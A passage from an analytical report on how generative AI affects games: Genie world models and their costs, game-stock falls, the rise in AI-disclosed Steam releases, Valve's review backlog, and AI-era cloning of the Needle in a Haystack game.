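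Players also expect the rules to stay the same. The bat in the RPG Maker fight usually dies after four hits because the game stores its health as a number. A generated bat might die after two hits or ten, depending on what the model predicts. In an online shooter, a server sends every player's machine everyone's position. If two players' scenes were generated separately, they would soon differ, so the model would have to produce matching views of a single scene. DeepMind listed interactions among several independent characters as an unsolved problem for Genie 3.

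Developers would also struggle to fix bugs. If a tester's character falls through the floor in a Unity game, the tester can repeat the steps until a programmer finds the fault. In a generated scene, the same steps may not produce the same fall, and there is no floor object for the programmer to repair.

Some games need very little of this. Scenery that changes behind the player's back might even suit the dream world of Yume Nikki.

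### Project Genie and the fall in game shares

Early world models retained information about a scene only very briefly. Oasis, which the companies Decart and Etched released in late 2024, generated a Minecraft-like world frame by frame. Willison (2024) noticed that when the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the player's location and generated a new world. Genie 2, announced that December, could retain some of what was out of view, but the public never got to use it. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and was the first in the series to respond in real time.

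The start-up World Labs took another approach with Marble, which opened to the public in November 2025. Marble generates a 3D scene once, and a developer can export it to a game engine. The scene stays the same and doesn't have to be generated again when a player returns, but somebody still has to build a game in it. Starling Lab (2026) draws a similar contrast between Genie and methods that reconstruct a real place from photographs.

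On 29 January 2026, Google opened Project Genie, an experimental service running Genie 3, to American subscribers to its AI Ultra plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The plan cost $125 a month, according to Sherwood News (2026). Game companies' shares fell sharply the day after the launch.

| Company | Fall in share price, 30 January | Market value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
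| Unity | 24.2% | $4.1 billion |
| Roblox | 13.2% | $6.9 billion |
| Take-Two | 7.9% | $3.9 billion |

The percentages come from Peters's *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*, and the dollar values from Fintool's *Google's AI World Generator Wipes $15 Billion Off Gaming Stocks* (2026). Unity's shares were down 28% at one point, from $38.40 to $27.80, according to prices in Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped*. Shares in Nintendo and CD Projekt, the Polish studio behind The Witcher, also fell.

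Unity's shares probably fell furthest because a world model looks like a substitute for a game engine. Its chief executive responded that such tools widen creative possibilities but aren't ready to replace engines, according to Asianet Newsable's *Unity Shares Tumble After Google Unveils AI World-Building Tool* (2026). In March, Take-Two's Strauss Zelnick gave his answer about assets and hits.

Both had money at stake, but DeepMind's own account of the technology supported them. At the Game Developers Conference in March, DeepMind said Genie 3's worlds began to lose consistency after about a minute, according to WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*. The previous August, it had claimed they stayed largely consistent for several minutes. TechSpot concluded from the talk that Genie 3 was not good enough for professional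 game development.

Investors had other fears too. Sherwood News describes the falls as part of a run of sell-offs that winter, in which investors sold shares in any industry that a new AI product appeared to threaten. High memory prices were also hurting the companies that make game hardware.

### Genie 4

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, and AI Ultra subscribers have had access since 18 November. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). It also generates sound, including background noise and conversation between characters.

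Players can type changes while they explore, such as new weather or another person. Google's Gemini models help with this. Gemini Omni, which also makes ordinary video, keeps the way things look and behave consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash plans events. If a player asks for a thief to rob a merchant and escape over the roofs, Flash splits the request into steps, checks the frames for whether each step has happened, and revises the plan if the player interferes.

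Google admits that objects and visual details can drift in long sessions or after complicated edits, and lists complex interactions and spatial accuracy as open problems. Popular AI collected examples that users of the forum Hacker News had found in Google's own launch videos. A castle tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, well inside the two-minute limit. A motorcyclist gained a helmet, although Google's prompt had specified that he wore none. These few examples came from viewers looking for faults, so they don't show how often such changes happen. But they appeared even in clips that Google had shortened and had presumably chosen because they were among its better ones.

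Controls are slow as well. 凤凰网 reports that, on a good connection, the picture responds to a key press in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and to typed changes in one or two seconds. A half-second delay after each tap would make Flappy Bird unplayable. Play also stutters noticeably if a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to reach the data centre and return, and for now all the data centres are in the United States.

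Google suggests using Genie 4 to plan film shots and make early game prototypes, according to *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (gen-ai.news, 2026). Both uses can tolerate inconsistencies in the scene, such as a tower that changes position.

### Paying for every minute

Developers have been able to build Genie 4 into their own software since 19 November. Google charges $17.50 per million tokens (small units of the model's output) of video, which is about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour. By comparison, a gaming PC drawing 300 watts uses about five cents of electricity an hour at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the player pays for it.

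Most of Genie 4's price seems to be for generating video, not for letting the player steer it. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes ordinary, non-interactive clips for $0.07 a second at the same resolution, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). That is $4.20 a minute, so Genie 4 costs 44% more. Google may be making a large profit or a loss on either model, so these prices don't show what each model costs to run.

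The table converts some sums from earlier sections into time in Genie 4.

| Sum of money | Amount | Play it would buy in Genie 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's share of a $10 game on Steam | $7 | 1 minute 9 seconds |
| GPT-6-Astra's average cost to rebuild a game in *GameRecreationBench* | $30.61 | 5 minutes |
| A month of AI Ultra | $125 | 21 minutes |
| The whole two-person budget | $180,100 | 496 hours, shared among all players |

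A coding agent can produce a rough conventional game for the price of five minutes in Genie 4, and people can then play that game for years. If Slotbound's first 200,000 buyers had each played for two hours in Genie 4, the computing would have cost $145 million. Slotbound's first-week sales were $1.33 million.

A $10 game that people play for ten hours earns its developer 70 cents an hour. For generated play to break even at that rate, its price would have to fall about 520-fold. Google has just cut the price of its ordinary video model by 30%, and reaching break-even would take about 18 cuts of that size. If the price fell tenfold every year, that would take a little under three years. If a world model were small enough to run on the player's own graphics card, the developer wouldn't have to pay for generation, though a smaller model would probably forget sooner and look worse.

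### More games in the stores, or fewer sales

World models in their present form are unlikely to add many games to Steam, because they don't produce a finished game that a developer can upload. A developer could sell a small program that sends the player's key presses to Google and shows the images that come back. But even Google's top standard tier allows only ten sessions at once, and the cost of running a popular game this way would bankrupt its developer.

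When a game is built with an engine or a coding agent, serving another player costs close to nothing, so a developer can release a hundred games and live on the one that sells. A world model generates scenes as each person plays, so costs rise with the number of players, and a hit costs far more to run than a game that fails. The free-entry model predicts a rush of new games only if developers earn something on each extra sale.

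Prototyping avoids this problem because only the developer plays. Generating 50 two-minute scenes would cost $605, compared with $20,250 for idea and design in the two-person budget. The developer would still have to rebuild the best scene in an engine, since Genie 4 doesn't create lasting 3D objects.

Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects the two approaches to merge into "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a scene, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). The code could then keep track of the lock, the score and the bat's health, fixing much of the memory problem. A small team might build a game out of plain grey boxes and use the world model for the art, which takes $45,500 of the two-person budget. But somebody would still have to pay for each minute of play, and at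 today's price $45,500 would cover about 18 seconds per copy sold.

If prices fell far enough and scenes lasted for hours, the larger threat would be to sales, because a player who could describe a game and start playing it would have less reason to buy one. Games that people buy mainly for their scenery would probably suffer first, and competitive games last, because their players all need the same rules. Copyright might limit what people can ask for. Video Games Chronicle noticed copyrighted characters in some of the first Project Genie worlds that users shared.

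Many players would still want to play what other people are playing, as they did with Among Us. Friends can't talk about playing the same game if each of them privately generates their own. Google has already added a gallery of users' worlds to Project Genie, according to らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026). If the gallery grows large, Google will have to decide which worlds to show first, as Roblox does on its home page.

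## Steam from 2024 to 2026: more games, AI disclosures and who earns

World models have probably added few games to Steam so far, but other AI tools seem to have added thousands. Steam has required developers to disclose AI use since January 2024, so anyone can count the games whose developers report it. The counts below come from SteamDB, a site that tracks the store, as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*.

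| Year of release | All games | With an AI disclosure | Without one | Share with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 16,194 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 16,493 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 17,243 | 42% |

Releases rose by 11,145 between 2024 and 2026, even with a month of 2026 left. Games with an AI disclosure account for 10,096 of that increase, or about 90%. The number of games without one grew by only 6%.

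Most of the growth in 2026 came in the second half of the year. In mid-2026 Steam was adding about 1,850 games a month, according to Sulka Haro's census of the store. At that rate it would have added about 11,000 by the end of June. By 4 December the total had reached 30,527, more than three times the number for 2020, according to Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026). Steam must therefore have added roughly 3,700 games a month in the five months after June.

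AI disclosures became more common over the same months. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reports that Haro found them on 30.8% of the 2026 games released by July. For the year's share to have reached 42% by December, close to half of the games released after July must have had one. Developers also declared AI use in 280 of 530 new demos in the last week of October, according to Playfeed's *Demo Week* (2026). Haro had extrapolated that AI games would reach half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, which already looks too late.

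The research firm Alinea Analytics counted about 230 releases with an AI disclosure in November 2026, far fewer than the average of more than 1,100 a month in SteamDB's figures. Alinea must be counting only some of the games that SteamDB counts.

### Why the labels don't prove that AI caused the rise

Many developers who use AI would have released a game anyway. A game with one AI-made painting gets the same label as a game that an agent wrote from start to finish, and big productions such as Crimson Desert and NBA 2K27 have it too. When a developer who releases a game every year starts using an image model, Steam gets one more labelled game and one fewer unlabelled game, and the total doesn't change. This may partly explain why the number of unlabelled games has almost stopped growing.

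Releases were also rising before AI could do much of the work of making games. Madanamootoo and Alla found that the number of new indie games on Steam grew by 8% in 2023, and that of all new games by about 15%. If releases had kept growing by 8% a year from 2024, Steam would have gained about 21,500 games in 2026, or about 24,300 at 15% a year. By the start of December, the actual total was already 8,100 games above the first figure and 5,200 above the second. By this estimate, AI and any other new causes explain between half and three-quarters of the rise since 2024. AI may also have contributed to growth in 2024 itself, which the estimate leaves out.

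Layoffs are the most plausible rival explanation. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey, 48% of respondents who had lost their jobs had not found another, and teachers reported that some were starting their own studios. Early-stage investment in game development also fell, from about $1.3 billion a quarter in 2021 to about $200 million at the end of 2025, so more people had to fund small games themselves.

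The timing doesn't rule out layoffs as a cause of the rise in releases. Layoffs peaked in 2024 and releases rose fastest in the second half of 2026, but someone who lost a job in 2024 could easily have taken two years to finish a game. AI is a better explanation, though, because new App Store apps and new itch.io pages also surged in 2026, and unemployed game developers can't explain a surge in apps of every kind.

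Developers may also have become more willing to disclose AI use. Valve rewrote its disclosure rule in January 2026, and Haro used archived copies of store pages to find out when each game's AI label appeared. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22% had added the label after release, many of them around the time of the new rule. The developers of Crime Scene Cleaner added theirs 20 months late.

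These late labels raise the total number of labelled games on Steam, but they don't inflate the 2026 row of the table, because SteamDB lists each game under its release year. If anything, they raise the 2024 and 2025 figures and make the increase look smaller. The increase looks larger when developers label new games that they would have left unlabelled in 2024.

### A census of 53,600 games

Haro, writing as fragwyz, in *Three years of AI on Steam*, recorded the AI disclosure, its text and an estimate of revenue for each of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Steam doesn't publish sales, but it does show how many people have reviewed a game. Haro assumed that every review stands for 30 copies sold:

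estimated revenue = reviews × 30 × list price

A $10 game with 100 reviews would therefore have sold about 3,000 copies and brought in about $30,000, of which the developer would keep about $21,000. The two-person game budgeted in the first section would need about 860 reviews to break even.

By this measure, the top 1% of games earned about 94% of revenue, and the top ten games earned about 62%. The median game with any reviews made around $300, and 28% of games had no reviews at all. A study by Totally Human Media, which covers Steam games from all release years, puts the top 1%'s share lower, at 84.6%.

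AI games reached 100 reviews at only about 55% of the rate of other games. Haro compared games released in the same month, so the gap doesn't arise from older games having had longer to sell. If the ratio still holds now that 42% of new games carry the label, AI games make up this share of the games that reach 100 reviews:

(0.42 × 0.55) ÷ (0.42 × 0.55 + 0.58) = 28%

So AI games fail more often, but developers release so many of them that AI games still make up more than a quarter of the modest successes. This fits the model of random draws from the economics section if newcomers are somewhat worse than existing developers but can still succeed.

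The ratio had not improved in two years, which is a little surprising because the models had improved a lot. Better tools may also have attracted less experienced developers, who pulled the average back down. Reimers and Waldfogel found something similar in books, where most of the gap between AI titles and others was due to who used AI.

AI games' share of estimated sales grew from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. The share varies widely from quarter to quarter because the two best-selling AI games usually bring in about half or more of the quarter's revenue from AI games.

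Haro also compared the disclosures of 138 successful AI games, each with at least 1,000 reviews, to those of 400 flops. The successful games were three times as likely to mention AI voices (24% against 8%) or translation (18% against 6%), while the flops were more likely to mention AI art. The difference probably reflects the size of the projects, since a game needs a lot of dialogue before AI voices are worth having, and some foreign customers before translation is.

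The revenue estimates are rough. Sales per review vary from game to game, and the formula ignores discounts and lower prices in poorer countries. It also assumes that buyers of AI games are as likely to leave a review as other buyers. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports an analyst's finding that the AI label can cut a game's review count by about 53%. If the label discourages buyers from leaving reviews, the census underestimates AI games' sales. If it discourages people from buying, the 55% partly reflects dislike of AI rather than the quality of the games. The data also stop in July, before the busiest months.

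### Games that hardly anyone plays

Of the 11,127 items released on Steam in November 2026, only 1,925 (17%) ever had ten or more people playing at once, according to Alinea's figures in VGC's *83% of Steam games released last month* (2026).

Those items include demos and DLC (add-ons for existing games) as well as games. GaugeDB's *How many players do new Steam games get?* (2026) points out that Steam always shows zero players for DLC, even for Elden Ring's popular expansion Shadow of the Erdtree, because people play it through the main game. GaugeDB tracked 1,471 full games released between 19 and 27 November and found that 74.3% stayed below ten players in their first week. When it added demos, DLC and similar items, the figure rose to 81.8%, close to Alinea's.

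| Most players at once in launch week | Share of new games |
| --- | --- |
| None seen | 7.9% |
| 1–9 | 66.4% |
| 10–99 | 17.6% |
| 100–999 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 1.3% |

The median game peaked at three players. Games priced under $5 did worst, with 85.9% never reaching ten players, compared with 59.4% of games priced at $20 or more.

A game that peaks at three simultaneous players may have sold more than three copies. Keeping three people in the game all day takes 72 players if each plays for an hour, though a short peak takes fewer. Some games will also find players later, as Among Us did. Still, a game with an audience this small is very unlikely to earn enough to pay its makers for a year's work.

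The share of Steam releases that find an audience has fallen, but the number has probably risen. Five years ago, Steam added only about 1,900 items a month, including demos and DLC. In November 2026, slightly more than 1,900 releases reached ten players at once, so at least some of the extra releases are finding players. Alinea's chart in Indie Tooling's *83% of November's Steam releases never passed 10 players at once* (2026) shows that the number of releases finding players has grown much more slowly than the total.

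### Where the money went

Use of Steam and spending on it are both still growing. The store recently had a record 43.5 million people logged in at once (Lee, 2026, *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones*), up from about 33 million in early 2023. Alinea estimates that customers spent $19.86 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, more than the record $17.7 billion for all of 2025.

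But new games got less of this spending. Indie Tooling gives Alinea's estimates of total spending and of the share that went to games released in the same year. The other figures in this table are calculated from those estimates.

| First half of | Total spending | On that year's games | On older games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $9.7 billion | $2.6 billion (27%) | $7.1 billion |
| 2026 | $11.1 billion | $2.3 billion (21%) | $8.8 billion |

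Spending on new games fell by about 11% while spending on older ones rose by 24%. Part of the fall may be due to chance. The three new games that sold the most copies in 2025 (R.E.P.O., Schedule I and PEAK) all came out in the first half of that year, and 2026 may have had fewer early hits. However, new games' share of spending had also slipped the year before, from 29% to 27%.

Older games have some lasting advantages. There are more of them every year, their prices fall, and the popular ones keep selling extras. Lee breaks down Steam's revenue only for South Korea, where revenue from games and DLC rose by 70% over five years and revenue from in-game purchases rose by 388%. A developer with a new $10 game gets no revenue from in-game purchases.

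Playing time is split even more unevenly. According to Valve, games released before 2024 accounted for about 85% of playing time on Steam that year. Valve usually publishes its yearly review in late December, so there is no figure for 2026 yet.

Little-played games can't have taken much of this money. In Haro's census, the bottom 99% of games earned about 6% of all revenue. If those games hadn't existed and their buyers had spent the same money on the top 1%, the top 1% would have earned about 6% more. The competition matters more to small developers, because that 6% is all they have to share.

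Unplayed games can also do harm by using up attention. Alinea thinks they are "sucking up a lot of oxygen", though not taking sales directly. Between 2023 and 2026 the number of releases more than doubled while the peak number of users rose by about 30%, so there were nearly 40% fewer peak users per new game.

### How many games earn a living wage

A solo developer costs $81,000 a year at the rate in the two-person budget, so a game has to gross about $116,000 on Steam to pay for a year of that person's time. Nobody seems to have published a count of the 2026 releases that have grossed that much.

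The nearest figures are for earlier years. Madanamootoo and Alla cite estimates that about 300 of the games released in 2025, or 1.5%, earned more than $1 million, and nearly half earned effectively nothing. Totally Human Media finds that 14.4% of all games on Steam have earned more than $100,000, but many of those have been on sale for a decade or came out when the store had far fewer games.

The number of new games earning a modest living probably didn't rise in the first half of 2026. New games together earned 11% less than a year earlier. If that revenue was split in the same proportions as before, slightly fewer games would have reached $116,000. But if revenue fell only because there were fewer hits, the number could have stayed the same.

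Typical earnings on Steam began falling long before generative AI. Totally Human Media estimates that the median 2026 release has made about $1,728, compared with about $15,000 for a typical 2016 release. Part of that gap exists because the older games have had ten years to sell. But the study also found that the median had fallen for 12 years in a row, so the decline began around the time Valve sped up its Greenlight approvals.

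After Steam's cut, $1,728 comes to about $1,200. That is almost nothing for a year's work, but for a game made in a week it would be a reasonable wage in much of the world. The maker would also get the $100 fee back. Low median earnings may therefore do little to discourage people who use AI to work that fast.

### Checking the oversupply forecast

In July 2026, Madanamootoo and Alla forecast how many games with Steam's "Indie" tag would come out each year. They extended a straight line through the totals for 2022 to 2025, and then made a second forecast that treated 2024 as the start of a faster trend.

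| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 12,181 | 13,973 |
| Faster trend since 2024 | 12,782 | 14,888 |

By 1 July, Steam had gained only 4,059 tagged games, a pace of about 8,200 a year and far below either forecast. Developers might already have been giving up on a crowded market, but the dip could also have been seasonal or a flaw in the data.

Later figures rule out a slump in total releases. The indie forecast is harder to check, because the published totals for the rest of 2026 cover all games, not just those tagged indie. About half of new games had the tag in 2025. If the share was the same in 2026, Steam had gained about 14,900 indie games by 1 December, slightly more than the higher forecast for 2027. But the early figures for 2026 imply a share of only about 37%, perhaps because players and developers often add tags some time after release. At that share,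 the total was about 10,900, and the year will probably end close to the lower forecast.

Their argument also depends on shrinking demand, which looks wrong for Steam so far, since its audience and revenue have reached new records. But the glut they predicted can happen without a shrinking audience. If players spend more each year but put the extra money into games they already know, developers of new games still face weak demand. This seems to have happened in the first half of 2026.

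### Twelve days in the queue

Valve usually takes three to five days to review a game before release. In *Updates to the Pre-Release Review Process* (2026), posted on 3 November, it admitted that reviews were taking up to 12 business days. It blamed much of the delay on games that fail and need another review, as quoted in VGC's *Steam says it's 'running behind' when reviewing pre-release games* (2026).

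Repeat reviews can overwhelm a queue quickly. Suppose Valve's staff can do 1,000 reviews a week and developers submit 800 new games. If one review in five ends in failure, each game needs 1.25 reviews on average, and the staff just keep up. If one in three fails, each game needs 1.5 reviews, or 1,200 in all. The backlog then grows by 200 a week, although nobody is submitting more games. (These numbers are invented, and in reality submissions were rising too.)

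A developer whose game failed its first review could wait nearly five weeks in total for two reviews. Radar Digital's *Steam* (2026) reports that the developers of Food Devils reached launch day without approval, and that those of Wheel Make It had to postpone their release by almost two weeks. In a poll for Probably Game's *Dealing with Steam Delays*, around 70% of developers had submitted early, moved their release date or risked missing it. The poll was small, and developers with problems were probably more likely to answer it. Missing a release date hurts a game on Steam because much of its visibility depends on selling well in its first days.

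Valve responded by adding to the checklist that developers complete before submitting a game. They now have to:

- run the game through Steam itself for at least five minutes
- name any extra Microsoft software that the game needs
- make sure that achievements and online saves work, if it has them
- mark at least five screenshots as showing gameplay

The five-minute rule is very basic, but Valve said it sometimes received games that nobody had ever launched through Steam. A game can run on its maker's computer and still fail for a customer who lacks the right software. First-time developers are the most likely to make this mistake, and AI has presumably brought in many of them.

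Valve's announcement didn't mention AI, as Kerr (2026) pointed out in *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days*. A week earlier, at an event for South Korean developers, Valve's Tom Giardino had said that the company didn't want to be "gatekeepers telling developers which tools they should or shouldn't use". The new rules fit that position, since a reviewer can check every item without knowing how the game was made.

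The rules should reduce the number of broken games in the queue, but they do nothing about working games that nobody wants. As coding agents improve, more of the games they build will pass on the first attempt. That would shorten the queue and let still more games into the store.

### 7,300 demos in one festival

Next Fest has grown even faster than the store. Alinea counted 4,400 demos in the June 2026 festival and 7,300 in October's, a rise of two-thirds in four months. Other published October figures measure different things. Alinea's record of 11,950 releases for the month covers games, demos and DLC across all of Steam, and Playfeed's 530 covers only demos that first appeared in one week.

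For the first two days of a festival, Steam shows demos almost at random, then recommends demos that each player seems likely to enjoy and buy. The random period gives unknown games a chance to be seen and presumably helps Steam learn which ones people like. But a player who saw 50 random demos in those two days would have had a 1.1% chance of seeing any given demo in June and a 0.7% chance in October. Unless many more people took part in October, each demo got about 40% fewer of these early views.

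Valve's Marc Wilkinson told developers at the South Korean event that many articles about a flood of poor games had relied only on those first two days. That is a fair defence of the festival for players, because the later recommendations hide much of the junk, but it is less reassuring for developers with no following, who depend most on the random period.

Developers who already had a following were still doing well in June. Among games that started the festival with more than 1,000 wishlists, the median game in every size group gained more wishlists than in February, according to figures from the marketing writer Chris Zukowski, cited by Indie Tooling. But each wishlist now leads to fewer first-month sales than it used to, so some of the extra wishlists may add little to sales.

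At the start of December, Valve cancelled the February 2027 Next Fest. It said it needed time to clear its backlog of submissions and to improve how the festival matches players with games. Until Valve brings it back, small teams will have one fewer way to collect wishlists from strangers, which will hurt teams without a following most.

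## The Needle in a Haystack clones

Small teams collect wishlists by showing a game months before they can sell it. Anyone who copies the idea in the meantime may release their version first. This happened in the autumn of 2026 to a game about looking for a needle in a haystack.

### From one video to fourteen imitations

On 22 August 2026 Nas, a developer at Studio Bitdot, posted a short video on Twitter of a prototype in which the player digs through five million pieces of hay to find one needle. Two days later the game still had no name, and its Steam page was due later that week, according to *There's A Game About Finding A Needle In A 5-Million-Piece Haystack* (Shepard, 2026). By 25 August the video had about 49 million views and lookalikes were already on Roblox, according to *"後追い"が"クローン"におかんむり* (焦生肉, 2026).

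The marketing writer Chris Zukowski, writing as zukalous (2026), reports in *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?* that the page for Needle In A Haystack Simulator went up within a week of the video. GamesRadar+'s *The Steam ripoff market is so bad* counted eight imitations on 14 September, including one called Needle in a Million Haystacks. Three days later, Zollner (2026), in *Viral Needle In A Haystack Simulator Spawns Countless Clones*, found more than ten. Some were due out before the original, which Bitdot had scheduled for the last quarter of the year. Nas put a red box on the game's Steam artwork to mark it as the original, and later jokingly apologised to Steam for starting the trend.

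One imitation, Needle In A Haystack by the studio NoGlyph, went on sale on 29 September, 38 days after the video. Another, A Game About Needle In A Haystack by Little Field Studios, followed on 16 October. The next day NoGlyph accused Little Field of stealing its code. *Devs Of Needle In A Haystack Clone Angry It's Been Cloned* (Parker, 2026) counted at least 14 imitations on Steam that weekend, when the original was still not on sale.

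### Stolen code, and perhaps AI

NoGlyph developer Jahvin wrote in *STOLEN CODE FROM OUR GAME*, a post on the rival game's Steam forum, that the hay in its trailer had looked familiar. The rival's main code file had a section called "Needlefield.ReferenceHay". NoGlyph found 13 classes (named bundles of code) with the same names as its own, and more than half of the functions in that part matched exactly.

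Little Field's game also contained some of NoGlyph's error messages, word for word. One referred to a shader, a small graphics program, that existed in NoGlyph's game but not in Little Field's. Parker reports that Jahvin also counted 39 methods identical byte for byte. The code matched demo versions NoGlyph built on 20 and 21 September, according to GamesRadar+'s *Dev who copied a popular game on Steam complains*.

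All of this comes from the accuser, but an error message about a missing part is very hard to explain as coincidence. The evidence that Little Field used AI is much weaker, and NoGlyph does not say so in its Steam announcement. Parker infers it because the matches look like the result of decompiling (turning a finished program back into readable code) with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Grayson (2026), in *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos*, says only that AI may have helped.

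AI has made decompiling easier. *AI Cloning Threatens To End Public Playtests For Video Games* (Walker, 2026) says that Claude Opus 5.5 can do work that used to take determined programmers months or years. But the file NoGlyph examined is a type that Unity produces, and these files usually keep the names of classes and methods. Free tools have turned them back into readable code for many years, so a person could have copied NoGlyph's demo this way without AI.

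For most of the other imitations, the evidence of AI use is reporters' impressions. Zollner suspected AI because the games appeared so quickly and a few had logos that resembled ChatGPT's images, though most of the games' pages had no AI disclosure. GamesRadar+'s *The Robloxification of Steam* says that many of the imitations evidently use generative AI, but doesn't explain the basis for this claim.

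Parker saw no sign of vibe coding in NoGlyph's own game, which beat the original to the store, and Grayson calls it a handmade copy. So the copy that probably hurt the original most may have been made with little help from AI. Simple games have always been easy to copy quickly. In 2014, 60 new Flappy Bird copies appeared in one day. A source quoted by 404 Media says of cloning in general that AI "just amplifies the amount that people can do".

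Little Field's game disappeared from Steam around 20 October, according to SteamDB data cited by GamesRadar+. The data don't include a reason. Valve probably removed the game, though Little Field could have withdrawn it. Imitations that copied only the idea were still easy to find on Steam the next day. Steam users had little sympathy for NoGlyph, and some called the theft karma.

### What the law protects

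Copyright covers a game's code and art but not its rules or ideas, so anyone may make a game about finding a needle in a haystack, but nobody may copy another studio's code. NoGlyph relied on ideas being unprotected when it copied Bitdot, and on code being protected when it accused Little Field.

A game can still infringe copyright without copying any code. In 2012 an American court ruled against the makers of Mino, a copy of Tetris. They had written their own program but reproduced details of Tetris's appearance, such as the shapes of the pieces and the dimensions of the playing field. Bitdot would find it harder to win such a case, because any game about searching a haystack has to show a lot of hay. Trademark law covers names, but a common phrase that describes the game is difficult to claim as a trademark.

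A developer with clear proof of copied code may not need to sue, because American law protects a store from liability for its sellers' infringements if, among other things, it removes the infringing material once the owner complains. This helps the victims of careless copiers. Little Field's game still contained NoGlyph's error messages, but a coding agent could have renamed and rewritten everything. The result might still infringe, but NoGlyph would have found that much harder to prove. A lawsuit that goes to trial can easily cost more than the whole $180,100 budget of the two-person game.

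Games made entirely by AI have weaker protection. American copyright requires a human author. An appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, in a case about a picture whose owner said a machine had made it alone. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts does not generally give a person enough control to count as the author. People can own what they add themselves, including how they select, arrange and edit AI material.

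Someone who gets a whole game from one sentence may therefore own very little of it, and a rival could reuse its pictures at little legal risk. The developer of Slotbound, who spent about a year directing, testing and revising, is in a much better position, but might have to show a court which parts came from a person. In the United States, the people who can make games most cheaply with AI have the least protection against copying, though the rules differ between countries.

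### Two games that went behind closed doors

The law does not protect ideas, so some developers have tried to protect their games by showing less of them. On 16 October 2026, the publisher Alliance Arts cancelled the public demo of Drunken Goddess Reflux, a drinking game in the style of Russian roulette, three days before it was due. *A Game Studio Has Cancelled Their Steam Demo* (Parreno, 2026) quotes a statement in which the publisher said it feared that imitations "could be quickly produced using AI or other tools" and released first.

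Alliance Arts also canceled the public demo because it decided it lacked the staff to enforce planned restrictions on sharing and streaming footage, according to Joshua (2026), in *Drunken Goddess Reflux Public Demo Canceled Over AI Imitation Concerns*. Most of the headlines left this reason out. The company instead offered closed online sessions to a limited number of players. The game's release date is 8 December.

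Digital Sun, the Spanish studio behind Moonlighter, is making ReVamp, in which the player builds and defends Dracula's castle. On 19 October, it replaced a planned public playtest on Steam with a smaller one on its Discord server from 29 October. VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026) calls this a cancellation, but also quotes the studio as hoping to open the public test around January. Games Jobs Direct's *ReVamp Developer Digital Sun Restricts Playtest Over AI Cloning Fears* (2026) points out that the studio did not claim anyone had copied ReVamp.

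The two companies' fears seem reasonable given the dates in the haystack case. NoGlyph took 38 days to go from somebody else's video to a game on sale, and Little Field released its alleged copy less than four weeks after NoGlyph built its demo. Players would have had the Drunken Goddess Reflux demo for seven weeks before release. ReVamp is due in March 2027, so even a test in January would leave a fast copier enough time, although a castle-building game should take longer to copy than a haystack game.

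But keeping a demo private would not have helped Bitdot. The first imitators worked from a video, and one of them released a demo before Bitdot did. To protect the idea, Nas would have had to hide the video too, and would have lost the audience it attracted. If only one view in a thousand had led to a wishlist, 50 million views would have produced 50,000 wishlists, at least five times the number that usually gets a game onto Steam's Popular Upcoming list. Bitdot's more avoidable mistake was not having a Steam page ready on 22 August, so interested viewers had nowhere to save the game.

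### What a demo is worth

Whether to release a demo depends on how much it would add to sales and how much an imitation would take away. In the invented figures below, both games sell for $10, the developer keeps $7 of each sale, and an imitation that comes out first halves the original's sales.

| | Unknown game | Game with many wishlists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue without a public demo | $21,000 | $700,000 |
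| With a demo, if nobody copies it first | $31,500 | $735,000 |
| With a demo, if somebody does | $15,750 | $367,500 |
| Chance of copying at which the demo stops paying | 67% | 9.5% |

The demo raises the unknown game's sales by half, because hardly anyone would otherwise have heard of it. The gain is $10,500 and the possible loss from copying is $15,750, so the demo is worthwhile unless the chance of being copied is above 67% (10,500 ÷ 15,750). The famous game gains only 5% from a demo, so a much smaller risk would cancel the gain. Only the extra risk from the demo counts, since people can also copy a game from its trailer.

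This may help explain why an established publisher and an established studio pulled back. One of the two games was already among the most wishlisted on Steam, according to GamesRadar+'s *Devs are canceling their demos to stop AI users*. A closed test still gives such a developer feedback and bug reports, and the lost publicity matters less.

The risk for an average demo is probably tiny. October's Next Fest had about 7,300 demos by Alinea's count and more than 8,000 by Walker's. If copiers had beaten 50 of them to market, that would be less than 1%. The risk is higher for games already attracting attention, because copiers don't choose at random.

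The assumption that an imitation halves a game's sales may also be too pessimistic. Meccha Chameleon reached 20 million copies sold after its Roblox imitations had overtaken it in players. If an imitation took only a tenth of sales, the unknown game would earn more with a demo even if somebody was certain to copy it. The famous game would also earn more with a demo as long as the chance of copying was below 48%.

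### Which games are worth copying?

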